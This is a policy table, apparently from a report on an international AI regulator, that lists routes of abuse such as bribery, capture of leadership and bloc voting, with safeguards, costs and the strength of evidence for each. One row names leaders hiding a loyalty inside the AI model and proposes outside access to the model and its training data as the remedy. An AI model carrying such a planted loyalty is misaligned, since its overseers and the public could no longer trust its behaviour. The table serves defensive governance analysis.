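The table pairs each main route of abuse with the safeguard that addresses it most directly. Evidence counts as "strong" only if the safeguard has been tested in an international regulator, and none has.

| Route of abuse | Main safeguard | Cost or new weakness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government installs a loyal head | Open search and one long term | Fewer applicants; little to lose near the end | Weak: UN appointments show the problem, but nobody has tested the remedy |
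| A company buys an exemption | Random retesting by a separate team, with a real threat of prosecution | Delay; bribes may take other forms | Moderate for money, from Olken and Avis and colleagues; none for AI licences |
| An official accepts small bribes | Good pay combined with monitoring | Expensive; useless without a risk of dismissal | Moderate: hospital prices in one city |
| A company rewards an official with a later job | Paid waiting period | Fewer experts willing to join | Weak: individual careers |
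| An inspector sells secrets | Collecting less data and logging access | Inspectors may miss violations | Weak: mostly reasoning and a few cases |
| A large contributor threatens the head | Dismissal only by independent judges | A bad head stays longer | Weak: Bustani's case |
| The head blocks an investigation | Investigator whom the members elect | Governments compete for the post | Weak: UN practice |
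| Staff stay silent | Anonymous dissent, outside investigators and compensation | False or exaggerated complaints | Moderate that the problem exists; weak for the remedy |
| Officials treat an outsider unfairly | Fast, binding review | Delay; members can block judges | Weak: a few international courts and panels |
| Leaders hide a loyalty in the AI | Outside access to the model and its training data | More chances for theft | Moderate: experiments with planted behaviours |
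| One bloc controls the votes | Approval by several independent members | Deadlock | Weak: Intelsat's rules and calculations that assume independence |
| Powers outlast their purpose | Expiry of officials' discretion, but not of the training limits | An unnecessary halt may last too long | Weak: arms-control treaties |
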